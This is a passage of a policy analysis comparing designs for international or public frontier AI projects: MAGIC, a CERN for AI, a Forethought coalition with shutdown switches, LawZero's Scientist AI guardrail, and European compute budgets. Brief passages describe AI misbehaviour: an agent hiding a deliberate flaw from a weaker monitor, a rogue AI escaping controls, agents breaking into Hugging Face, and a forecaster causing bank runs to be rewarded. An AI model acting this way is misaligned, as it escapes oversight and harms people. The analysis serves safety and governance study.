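The best argument for a single project is that its staff would have nobody to race, at least inside the coalition. In Armstrong's model, teams cut back on safety because a rival might win. A project with no rivals could test an AI system for months, or stop work, without falling behind.

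Under the illustrative numbers used earlier, the chance of disaster with today's five companies is 11.3%. If one project replaced all five and was exactly as careful as one of them, the chance would fall to 5%, even though nobody else could contain its AI. If governments instead kept the companies and added three careful public labs, they would have to contain about 80% of failures to match that 5%.

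A joint project works only if it replaces the companies. If they carried on, it would be a sixth lab that might fail. The numbers also leave out the danger that the people who control an obedient AI will abuse it.

A joint project at a single site would be easier to guard than five separate labs, and its member countries could pool their chips. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that if trends continue, a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's, making it too expensive for almost any company. Countries that could not afford such a run alone might be able to share the cost.

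A single project would need only one set of safety rules, and one board could order a pause. With several labs, a pause works only if all of them obey it.

### The main designs

#### A worldwide monopoly

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the purest version of a single joint project, a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban everyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of compute. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, the leading model at the time. Cloud companies would refuse larger jobs, and governments would later track chips and restrict their export to countries that stayed out.

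MAGIC's researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. They would move on to stronger models only if they succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. A company could not work this way without being overtaken by a less careful rival, because safer designs would probably be less capable for the same compute. *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, likewise relies on the worldwide cap on compute to give the researchers time.

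The site would have no internet connection, researchers would know only their own part of the work, and anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the US military kept the Manhattan Project secret even though about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But Soviet spies at Los Alamos passed the bomb's design to Moscow, so the secrecy was less effective against a rival government than against the public.

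Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. Citing Bengio, they would therefore accept a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, each with its own scientific direction. That version of MAGIC differs from Bengio's network mainly in its ban on advanced AI development by anyone else. The paper does not take up the hardest part of the plan, which is whether governments would ever agree to the ban.

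#### A CERN for AI

"CERN for AI" can mean several different things. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, describes a version that would move all frontier training into one facility, with a separate agency to monitor how countries use compute. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, describes a single civilian project that would pool the resources of many countries and companies but could be spread across several sites.

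Elliot Jones surveys the idea in an essay in *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024), published by Chatham House, a British policy institute. The version he discusses most would study the safety of AI built by others instead of building its own. It could produce tests, auditing tools and datasets that companies have little reason to pay for, and give researchers an alternative to working for those companies.

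Jones thinks such a body would probably not control the most capable models. It would depend on companies to reveal how their systems work, would hear about dangers late, and might struggle to attract staff who want to work at the frontier. Some people also worry it would draw safety researchers away from the labs where they can see problems first-hand. Such a body could still be useful, but not for Bengio's purpose, because his labs need AI as capable as the system they are fighting.

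#### An allied partnership

Belfield proposes a partnership between companies and governments, led by the United States and including its allies. It is the last of four institutions in his plan, after national regulation, an international inspection agency and an agreement that only countries with certified regulation may import advanced chips. The partnership would begin with a pilot project. Governments would invest more if the pilot went well, bring the remaining frontier projects into the partnership, and finally negotiate with adversaries.

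Belfield thinks that as costs rise, the two likely alternatives are huge projects run by technology companies or by single countries. He argues that a joint project could be more legitimate, safer, more secure and less prone to misuse than either. Starting small also makes it more realistic than MAGIC. However, the partnership would be another well-funded competitor until the other projects joined, so most of the relief from racing would come only then.

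#### A project run by the US government

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, does not say whether the United States should centralise AI development. She asks how to make a government project less dangerous if one goes ahead, and recommends seven features:

- Reporting rules for technical staff, with emergency channels and protection for people who disagree.
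- Limits on risk that trigger a pause, which either leaders or technical staff could start.
- A board of technical experts, with legal power from Congress to block the training of a new model.
- Internal auditors, and a team that estimates the risk separately from the people managing it.
- A division that follows rival countries' progress and plans for crises, including an attempted power grab inside the project.
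- Research on ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI.
- Limits on how much AI research the project's own AI may do, with more oversight as the research speeds up.

She bases the emergency channel on CRITIC, the system US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff at an AI project might need something like it, because a model could become dangerous during training, before anyone outside the project had heard of it.

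These features would help a responsible government notice mistakes, but they would do much less against an irresponsible one, because every safeguard would depend on the state that ran the project. The board would have its own legal authority, but a president who controlled the world's most powerful AI might ignore the board.

### The case against a single project

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, compares having one project in the West with having several, looking at racing, power and security.

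A single project would reduce racing between Western labs, though probably by less than it seems. Teams inside the project might still compete, and governments could also restrain several separate labs through regulation. Competition sometimes improves safety, as when a lab looks for flaws in a rival's model or publishes safety research to look more responsible.

The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips could give the United States a bigger lead, which would leave it more room to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own labs, stealing more technology or even blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Bureaucracy and a loss of competing ideas might also slow the American project. And if leaders had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment. Rendall and colleagues judge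 that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so a Western merger might provoke it to start.

Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power, for three reasons. First, no competitor would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. Second, the project would have less reason to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would have weaker AI. Third, the project would be closer to the government, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. These conditions would make it easier for a small group to seize power, for instance by secretly training the AI to be loyal to them.

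Without outside experts, honest mistakes would also be harder to correct. Los Alamos could correct Livermore over the X-ray laser only because it had weapons experts of its own. If all the world's frontier researchers worked for one project, nobody else would have enough experience with similar systems to contradict them.

Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from, since it would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government. But it would also attract more determined attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. If each of five sites had the 2% yearly risk of theft guessed earlier, the chance of a theft from at least one of them would be 9.6% a year. A single site's risk would have to rise almost fivefold to match that. That is a large increase, though a theft from the single site could do more damage, because the thief would get everything. A very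 big project might also employ more people than several small ones combined, and each of them could leak secrets.

Forethought thinks nobody should be confident that centralising would be good, and its best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good because it concentrates power. This conclusion depends partly on how likely people think a rogue AI is. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10% and says that many others put it higher. A reader who puts it at 50% could accept every step of the reasoning and still prefer a single project, provided it really did slow the race. Forethought also says that how well either arrangement is designed matters more than which one is chosen.

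Some people accept that a single project is dangerous but think it is inevitable, because training will become too expensive for more than one. Forethought replies that if AI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both survive. The leader might also use AI to speed up its research until nobody can compete. To limit its lead without merging projects, Forethought suggests making the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one.

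### Giving a coalition control

If the main danger is concentrated power, several countries could run one project and check each other. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) sketches such a project based on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites.

The founding members would be the Five Eyes countries and four countries essential for making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to develop the AI. Other countries could buy shares. Those that stayed out but agreed not to train frontier models would get some of the profits and cheap access to AI. The members would refuse AI-related trade with everyone else.

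The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as which goals to give the AI or when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would have to persuade at least five others, and any four could block a major decision. The others could never overrule the United States, because they would have at most 48% of the votes combined.

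Half the data centres would be on American soil, so Forethought adds two physical protections in case the United States tried to take over. Every founder would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds agreed. Encryption protects stored weights better than a model in use, because the weights must be decrypted to run the model. The switches would therefore matter most. In the newsletter version of the note, *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept them. Its milder alternative is for each country to own some of the chips and be able to destroy its own, but the allies would then have no way to switch off the American ones.

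Forethought compares its plan with three others:

| Alternative | What the coalition does better | What it does worse |
|---|---|---|
| A US-only government project | Limits any one country's power, and may build a bigger lead by pooling resources | More bureaucracy, and more people who could leak secrets |
| Regulated private companies | Less racing and probably better security | More concentrated power and less innovation |
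| A project led by the United Nations | More feasible, with fewer concessions to authoritarian states | Less legitimate, and less likely to include China |

The note tentatively prefers the coalition, which seems to contradict the 2024 analysis. The difference is partly that the earlier note mostly considered an American project, while this one gives other countries votes and switches, and partly that this one worries more about what the winner could do. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought's overview of this work, says the first project to build AGI might grow into a world government without anyone planning it. If so, it matters a great deal that several democracies are in charge. But in a footnote to the newsletter version, the writer says he has become more hesitant about an international project. He now expects AI-driven research to cause a smaller jump in capability,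 and thinks companies may solve alignment because their customers want it.

Bengio's network protects better than the Intelsat plan against a takeover by one of the partners. If the United States seized the Intelsat-style project, its allies could try to switch off the data centres, but they would have no frontier AI of their own. In Bengio's network, they would still have working labs. However, his plan does not ban other frontier labs, so it does less to prevent racing and would not give anyone the time to slow down that Forethought hopes to gain from a monopoly.

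### Several teams inside one institution

A compromise would be to pool the money and the chips but keep separate research teams. CERN already works this way. According to Berkeley Lab, CERN's Large Hadron Collider has two large general-purpose detectors, CMS and ATLAS. They have different designs, and a separate collaboration of scientists runs each one and analyses its data.

On 4 July 2012, both collaborations announced a new particle at nearly the same mass, and it turned out to be the Higgs boson. A fault in one detector or one team's software was unlikely to produce the same signal in the other team's results, so the agreement was strong evidence that the particle was real. In December 2015, both collaborations reported hints of another, heavier particle, but these were due to chance and disappeared with more data, so two teams can agree and still be wrong.

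An AI institution could copy this by having two or three teams train models on different data with different methods. Each team would test its own model before seeing the others' results, then look for dangerous behaviour in the others' models. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a milder version, with a separate team for each approach to safety. Her teams would meet regularly and could merge to pursue a promising idea, which would save effort but also spread mistakes. *Building CERN for AI*, a European blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, would combine in-house teams with outside research programmes.

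The comparison with physics has limits. ATLAS and CMS share an accelerator, and AI teams would share data centres and security staff, so a failure in either could affect every team. If one team's AI escaped its controls, it might already be on the same network as the other teams. A false result at CERN also harms nobody while physicists wait for more data, but an AI team might not have time to wait.

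The table compares the three arrangements, assuming in each case that the private frontier labs have closed or joined.

| | One joint project | Several public labs | Several teams in one institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Least inside the coalition, but China may speed up | Some, though sharing discoveries would reduce it | Some rivalry for chips and prestige, which one director could restrain |
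| Security | One site to guard, but a thief could get everything | More sites and staff, with less to steal at each if they share carefully | One site, with barriers between teams to limit a theft |
| Concentration of power | Highest | Lowest, if the labs answer to different governments | High, because the same leaders control every team |
| Detection of error | Weakest, since no outsider has built a similar system | Strongest, if the labs use different methods | Good for technical mistakes, poor for mistakes by the leaders |
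| Speed | Most compute for each model, but more bureaucracy and fewer ideas | Less compute for each model, but more ideas | Shared compute that the leaders can move between teams |

Separate teams within a joint project would provide much of the technical checking that several labs do. They would take some compute, but there seems to be little reason to leave them out. However, the project's leaders could order all the teams to hide a problem. Only labs under different governments protect against that, which is the best reason to choose Bengio's design.

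The comparison changes if the private companies keep building frontier AI, as Bengio expects. A single public project would not prevent a race in that case, so it would lose its biggest advantage. But it would have a better chance of matching the companies than several smaller labs would, since it would get all the public money and chips. With a limited budget, governments might have to fund only one lab if they want it to be able to match a rogue AI.

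### The case for not building at all

Some people who take rogue AI seriously think no public body should build frontier models. The post *A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead* argues that the world lacks enforcement and political will more than research. According to the post, the politically realistic version of a CERN for AI is a new lab two or three generations behind the companies, which would do little for safety. A version that paused private work and merged the leading companies could do a lot, but the post says those companies are unlikely to agree.

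The post recommends an international treaty that sets red lines no AI developer may cross, and then an agency to check that countries comply. The agency would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and supports inspections. The post says that the heads of the three leading AI companies have called for international oversight. It also argues that governments can agree on a treaty before working out the technical details, as they did with the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals, which they strengthened over time.

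The Montreal Protocol is an encouraging precedent, but it was an easier case because, as Hausenloy and colleagues note, industry could switch to safer chemicals. Companies have no equally useful substitute for frontier AI, so they would lose more by complying. Software is also harder to inspect than a chemical plant, and Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles. Most of these plans therefore control compute instead.

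Governments could also shape the private labs without building AI themselves. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes opening AI companies to investors around the world, within rules set by governments, and argues that this would be more practical than a joint project if AGI is close. Shares would spread the profits more widely, but they would not give any other country an AI it could use if the company or the company's government misbehaved.

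Bengio replies to all these plans that people will need capable AI to defend themselves when rules fail. This is already partly hard to dispute, since a treaty signed tomorrow could not recall the open-weight models that people have downloaded, and a state could break the treaty in secret. Forethought's series overview offers a way to combine the two positions by banning only the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that can automate AI research, and encouraging useful ones such as forecasting. Forethought is unsure whether this is technically possible. A defensive AI that is good at finding software flaws might also be good at improving AI software.

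But governments may not need to train models themselves to get capable defences. They could pay companies for access, or require them by law to help the victims of an attack. A legal right to use a suitable model would have helped Hugging Face investigate its break-in, and would have cost much less than a new frontier lab.

Buying access works less well if the supplier's own AI has gone rogue or if the supplier's government forbids it to help. Governments could prepare for a rogue AI by signing contracts with several companies. Preparing for a ban is harder for countries outside the United States, because all the leading companies are American. For those countries, a public lab would be insurance against losing access to American AI, but it would be worth paying for only if it could keep up with the American companies.

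A country can combine building with verification, as MAGIC and Belfield's plan both do, but the order matters. Starting with talks and inspections would give China less reason to distrust the network, but if the talks failed, the democracies would have lost years they could have used to build defences.

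## The labs governments fund now and what the frontier costs

No government has funded Bengio's network, but several have begun funding projects that resemble one of its labs. Canada and Germany are backing a nonprofit that shares his mission. Seven European states plan a nonprofit lab with a different mission, and the EU is lending its supercomputers to a consortium led by a private company. All these projects have far less computing power than the leading companies.

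### LawZero

Bengio launched the Montréal nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. It began with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). In February 2026, Hemmadi reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* that the Canadian government had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer".

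On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would together provide up to C$300 million, a little over US$200 million. The announcement does not state each country's share or an end date. LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computers in Canada with two local companies, Hypertec and 5C. The chipmaker Nvidia had already donated computing resources, as LawZero (2026) announced in July.

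LawZero meets more of Bengio's conditions than any other project. It is a nonprofit with its own board, it works on protecting people from dangerous AI, and two democracies will supply most of its money if the full sum arrives. BetaKit reports that it chose to be a nonprofit to be "insulated from market and government pressures". The ministers who announced the funding had national aims as well as safety in mind. Canada's industry minister, Mélanie Joly, spoke of jobs and of helping Canadian industries compete. Those aims fall far short of the economic dominance Bengio wanted to forbid, but they depart from the single mission he described.

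The biggest gap is the lack of labs besides LawZero. A LawZero office in Berlin would share its board, methods and probably its mistakes, so it would add little redundancy. LawZero is also small. Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that it had roughly 40 staff in July and planned to have 100 within a year and well over 300 eventually. Its managers want to start with a tool that attaches to other developers' models, and do not intend to build their own frontier model in the short term.

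### The European Future AI Initiative

France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative in Paris on 2 December 2026, with the European Commission's support. According to the news site Libnanews, a public consortium will hold the states' shared computing capacity and own a nonprofit company that runs the lab. The lab will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. This is close to what Bengio meant when he called CERN nongovernmental, although states own the consortium.

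The French presidency values the first phase at more than €1 billion, but much of that is not cash. Super Express's *Polska rusza do wyścigu o sztuczną inteligencję* reports that AMD, an American chipmaker, and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group, have promised more than €800 million over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The seven states are considering contributing 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by a GPU, the type of chip that trains most AI models.

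Whether governments would pay for most of the lab, as Bengio wanted, depends on the price of those hours. At €2 each, which is only a guess at a fair price, 500 million hours would be worth €1 billion, more than the companies' share. At €1 each, they would be worth €500 million, and the companies would be the main funders. If the states provided much less than they are considering, the companies would be the main funders at either price.

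The lab also has a different purpose. It will work on models of the physical world, which predict how a scene will change after an action, and on new training methods, simulation and tools for science. Its mission does not include defending people against rogue AI. The founders want open science and possibly spin-off companies, but have not decided which results or model weights the lab will publish. Bengio's labs would keep their most important work secret, so this lab would have to change both its mission and its rules to join his network. It should start work in 2027, which leaves some time to argue for those changes.

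### EUROPA, Apertus and the German competition

In June 2026 the EU chose the EUROPA consortium to build an open frontier model in all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Domyn, an Italian company that sells AI to banks, governments and heavy industry, leads the consortium. The prize is up to 2.5% of the computing capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's network of public supercomputers, for one year.

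EUROPA fails most of Bengio's tests. A company is in charge, the aim is to help European businesses and public services, and the consortium will publish the model for anyone to use, including attackers. The EU also picked only one winner, and *Sovereign Compute* points out that the EU has no fallback if EUROPA fails.

Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, selected ten teams from five European countries, each of which can receive up to €26.5 million to build a lab that could compete with the United States and China over the coming decade (SPRIND, 2026). The total budget is €125 million, so at most four teams can receive the maximum. This is the closest any government has come to Bengio's idea of funding several labs with different approaches, but the teams compete with each other and have no defensive mission.

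In September 2025, two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose weights, training data and code are open to everyone. The larger version has 70 billion weights, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so this needed about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Apertus shows that public institutions can train a large model competently, but the frontier was far beyond GPT-4 by then, so whether they can keep up with it remains unproven.

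| Bengio's condition | LawZero | European initiative | EUROPA | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, outside government | Yes | Nonprofit, under a public owner | No, a company leads | Nonprofit, but public institutions |
| Mostly public money | Yes, if the full sum arrives | Depends on the GPU-hours | Public computing time | Yes |
| Several democracies | Two | Seven | The EU | One |
| Defence against rogue AI | Yes | No | No | No |
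| Secret sharing with sister labs | No sister labs | No, aims for open science | No, open model | No, fully open |

### How Scientist AI would work

LawZero's main project is Scientist AI, a system that would make predictions without having goals of its own. Bengio and twelve co-authors first proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Most developers are instead building agents, AI systems that pursue goals by taking actions. Bengio thinks agents pick up unwanted goals during training, both by imitating human writing, which is full of human drives, and by learning to give answers that people approve of.

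Scientist AI would avoid the first problem by relabelling its training data. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a web page's sentence "global average temperatures will rise by at least 1.5°C by 2035" becomes a record that a particular person made that claim in a particular context. Only information such as direct measurements, the output of computer programs and proven mathematics counts as fact. The system then has to explain why people wrote what they wrote, and it has no reason to adopt their goals.

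Developers can avoid the second problem by never rewarding the system for the effects of its predictions. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can frighten customers into withdrawing their money, which makes the bank fail. An AI rewarded whenever its published forecasts came true could learn to cause bank runs. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training Scientist AI only on a fixed set of data, so that the effects of its answers never feed back into its training.

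#### Blocking another system's actions

As a guardrail, Scientist AI would check an agent's actions before they took effect. Imagine an agent that is about to run a command on a company's computers. The guardrail would estimate the probability of a particular harm, such as a break-in, if the command ran and if it did not. It would block the command if the difference was too large. Bengio and colleagues measure the difference in log-odds. If *p* is the probability of harm with the action and *q* the probability without it, the guardrail blocks the action when

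$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}>\alpha$$

where *α* is a limit that people set in advance. Take *α* = 2 and a 0.1% chance of a break-in without the command. If the command raises the chance to 0.5%, the difference is 1.6 and the command can run. If it raises the chance to 1%, the difference is 2.3 and the guardrail blocks it.

Log-odds make the guardrail strict about actions that make a very unlikely disaster less unlikely, which is sensible for rare catastrophes. But the same limit would allow an action that raised the chance of harm from 50% to 60%, because the log-odds rise by only 0.4. During an attack, when harm is already likely, people would need a much lower limit or a second rule.

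The guardrail could answer immediately or run for longer before answering. In the slower mode, a second component generates possible explanations, the predictor estimates how likely each one is, and the system averages the results. The system could also show people the explanations it used, which would help them check a warning from only one AI.

#### What LawZero has shown so far

So far the case for Scientist AI is mostly mathematical. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few of the possible predictors do this, and the training never rewards it. The result depends on these assumptions, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes experiments that could test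 them, but only as proposals.

Relabelling the data is essential, but the paper lists only what it must achieve and does not give a complete method for doing it. Somebody also has to decide which records count as facts, and a mistake there could affect every prediction. The LawZero research page includes an experiment in which existing open models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal workings. This helps show whether an AI might notice it is being trained, but it is not a test of Scientist AI.

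The proof also covers only hidden goals inside the predictor, not ordinary errors, misuse, or a larger agent that someone builds around it. A guardrail with no goals of its own could still approve a dangerous action if nothing in its data indicated the danger.

Even a perfect guardrail would work only on systems whose owners had installed it. It could have stopped OpenAI's agents before they broke into Hugging Face, if OpenAI had connected it to them. It could not stop a terrorist who ran an open-weight model without it, or a rogue AI that had already escaped to other computers. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Bengio acknowledged that somebody could remove the guardrail. Scientist AI would therefore make a lab less likely to produce a rogue AI, but would do much less to help other labs contain one.

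Bengio now also wants to turn the predictor into an agent. People could ask it how likely each possible action was to achieve a goal safely, and then carry out the best one. An agent like that could help fight a rogue AI on other people's networks, but LawZero would need to show that it was still safe when it acted on its own.

### The computing gap

The European initiative's 100 million GPU-hours a year are equivalent to about 11,400 chips running without pause. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, manages at 40% of its top speed. The yearly total is then

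$$10^8\times3{,}600\times(4\times10^{14})\approx1.4\times10^{26}$$

That is about seven times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, but less than a third of the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025.

The result depends heavily on the chips, and the founders have not said which machines they will use or where those machines are. AMD chips are plausible because AMD is a partner. Alice Recoque, a public supercomputer planned in France, will use AMD's MI430X, which AMD says has 432 gigabytes of memory, more than five times as much as a standard H100. But nobody has confirmed that the initiative will get time on that machine, and memory is only a rough guide to training speed. The chips in some older European machines would be much slower than the H100.

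| Useful operations per second, per chip | Total for 100 million hours | Share of Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 × 10¹⁴ (older chip) | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 9% |
| 4 × 10¹⁴ (H100) | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 29% |
| 10 × 10¹⁴ (newer chip) | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 72% |

Even the last row probably overstates the hours one model would get, because the lab plans to divide its hours among several projects and will need some for experiments and for running its models. If the hours come from machines in different countries, combining them into a single training run will also be hard.

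EUROPA probably has less. The EU has not said how many chips EUROPA's share of EuroHPC amounts to, but the network's largest machine seems to have about 25,000. If the whole network were equivalent to 100,000 H100s, which is a generous assumption, EUROPA's 2.5% would be 2,500 chips, which could do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. That is about one and a half times the compute used to train GPT-4, but the contest is for a model that outperforms the best existing systems on a range of tasks, according to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026).

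#### The gigafactories

The EU has a much larger plan for computing. It is inviting bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", data centres for training and running advanced AI. Up to €10 billion would come from the EU and its member states, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* adds that the organisers expect at least €20 billion more from private investors. By contrast, Tom's Hardware put the 2026 investment plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion. The EU plan's public money, spread over several years, is less than 2% of that.

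That comparison exaggerates the problem for a single public lab, because the four companies are building for millions of customers and most of their spending doesn't go toward training one frontier model. A more useful measure is what one gigafactory could do. The four smaller gigafactories must each have the equivalent of at least 75,000 high-performance chips, according to Income Magazine's *Pentru a rămâne în cursa inteligenței artificiale, Uniunea Europeană lansează o licitație*, and the three larger ones at least 100,000, according to Agence Europe. If its chips were H100s, one of the larger sites could repeat Grok 4's training in less than five months.

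Europe is therefore already planning machines that could train a 2025 frontier model. But the first should open around 2028, and the largest training runs are growing. Grok 4 used about 24 times as much training compute as GPT-4, which was a little over two years older, an increase of almost fourfold a year. If that growth continued, a leading run in mid-2027 would need about sixteen times as much compute as Grok 4. A larger gigafactory would take more than six years to finish that run with H100s, or two and a half years with chips 2.5 times as fast. All seven sites together could finish it in about five months with the faster chips, if they could work as one machine.

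Governments would also have to reserve the chips for a lab, because the plan is to sell time on them to companies, universities and public bodies. The companies bidding want to serve their own customers. One French consortium, which includes EDF, Orange and Capgemini, presents its site as a way for European businesses to train and run AI on their own terms.

### Staff and the total bill

Chips are the largest cost, but staff alone could quickly use up LawZero's C$300 million grant. If each employee costs US$250,000 a year, including overheads, the 300 people LawZero eventually wants would cost US$75 million a year. The grant would then last less than three years, with nothing left for computers. With 100 people for five years, about US$90 million would remain. At US$2 an hour, that would buy 45 million GPU-hours, about an eighth of the amount used to train Grok 4.

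Those salaries may be too low for a frontier lab. Companies can offer their best researchers shares that may become very valuable, which a nonprofit cannot. Some people will accept less pay for work they believe in, and LawZero has recruited on that basis, but five labs would need many more such people.

A rough yearly budget for one public lab at the 2025 frontier might look like this. The prices and staff numbers are assumptions.

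| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| One training run the size of Grok 4's | 350 million GPU-hours at $2 | $0.7 billion |
| Experiments, and running the finished model | The same number of hours again | $0.7 billion |
| Staff | 500 people at $400,000 | $0.2 billion |
| Total | | $1.6 billion |

Five labs would cost $8 billion a year, which a group of rich democracies could afford. For comparison, EuroHPC's whole budget for 2021 to 2027 is €8.2 billion, according to РБК-Україна's *ШІ-суперкомп'ютер за 450 млн доларів*.

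Keeping up with the frontier would cost much more than catching up once. If each year training runs grew fourfold and the price of each operation fell by a third, the chip bill would be about seven times higher by mid-2027. One lab would need about $10 billion a year, and five would need $50 billion. Nobody outside the companies knows whether their newest models have followed that trend, so these estimates could be far too high. But they support the case for funding one or two well-equipped labs before trying to fund five.

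### Whether a public lab has to match the frontier

Supporters of public labs can reply that a defender might not need the best model, or might be able to get one for less than these sums.

#### Defending with a weaker AI

A guardrail has some advantages over the agent it monitors. It can see the agent's past actions, take longer to evaluate a new one, and block anything it cannot interpret. Checking a plan is often easier than inventing one, so a guardrail somewhat weaker than the agent might be good enough.

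An agent clever enough to hide what it is doing might write a program with a flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake, and a weaker guardrail could miss it. Blocking everything unclear would be safe, but companies would soon switch off a guardrail that stopped most of their agents' work. LawZero seems to accept that a weaker guardrail is not enough, since its ultimate aim is to train guardrails at least as capable as the models they monitor, according to Weights & Biases' *Yoshua Bengio launches a non-profit 'LawZero'*. A weaker AI would be more useful for jobs that defenders can finish before an attack, such as finding and repairing old software flaws.

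#### Staying a few months behind

A public lab that trained its own models on the budgets now under discussion would be years behind the leading companies. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, algorithmic efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year. By early 2027, a lab could match Grok 4 with roughly a quarter of the compute Grok 4 used, which is a little less than the European initiative's full yearly allowance on H100s. If the lab spent the whole year on that run, it would finish in early 2028 with a model about as good as the best of mid-2025. Even this assumes that the lab knows the companies' latest methods, many of which are secret.

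Starting from an open-weight model would be much faster. The best open models are only months behind the leaders, and a lab can download one for free. LawZero's early work uses open models for this reason. But the lab would depend on other developers, many of them Chinese, to keep releasing new ones. It would also inherit any hidden flaws in their models, and an attacker could study the same weights.

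A six-month lag is tolerable for repairing software and investigating attacks, but more dangerous when defending against a company's newest model, especially if AI-driven research doubles the company's progress in that time.

#### Finding a cheaper method

Bengio hopes that Scientist AI will be both more capable and more honest than today's models. In the interview with Wiblin, he said that it could reuse most of the techniques and data behind existing models and need not cost more to train. A frontier-scale version would still need billions of dollars, and LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors by the time of the interview.

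Scientist AI might also cost more to run. If it evaluated 20 explanations for each action, it would need at least 20 times as much computation as a quick answer. That is affordable for an occasional dangerous command but not for every step thousands of agents take. LawZero could use the quick mode for most actions and the slow mode for the few that looked suspicious, but the quick mode might miss the most carefully hidden attacks.

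A different training method would be valuable even if it were no cheaper, because an AI trained on relabelled data with a different objective might detect a danger that every commercial model had missed. This is the best reason to fund LawZero while it is still far from the frontier. The European initiative's work on new training methods could help in the same way, but neither project is guaranteed to produce a breakthrough that makes up for a shortage of chips.

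#### Buying or licensing a model

Governments could arrange a licence in advance, as they already do with computing. France, for example, has promised to order €100 million of capacity from any gigafactory on its territory. An order for defensive AI could commit a company to supply a model and a team of experts in an emergency.

A licence that included a copy of the weights would remove the risk of losing access, and a public lab could study the weights and add its own guardrail. But companies would be reluctant to hand over their most valuable secret.

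An older model would be easier to obtain. Forethought proposes making the leader sell weights trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute, which combines the number of operations with the efficiency of the algorithms. If operations grow fourfold a year and efficiency grows 2.5-fold, effective compute grows tenfold, so those weights would be about a year behind. A public lab using them would be further behind than one using the best open-weight models, but it would know where the weights came from and could keep its modified version secret.

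Buying from a smaller national company doesn't guarantee independence either. In April 2026 Canada's Cohere bought Aleph Alpha, one of Europe's two most prominent AI companies, which raised doubts about its commitments to European sovereignty, as *Sovereign Compute* notes. A licence would need to remain valid if the company were sold. LawZero is considering partnerships with companies, including Cohere, to build its methods into their models. Such partnerships are probably a more realistic use of C$300 million over the next few years than trying to train a rival to GPT-6 Astra.

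## Keeping the labs independent of governments and companies

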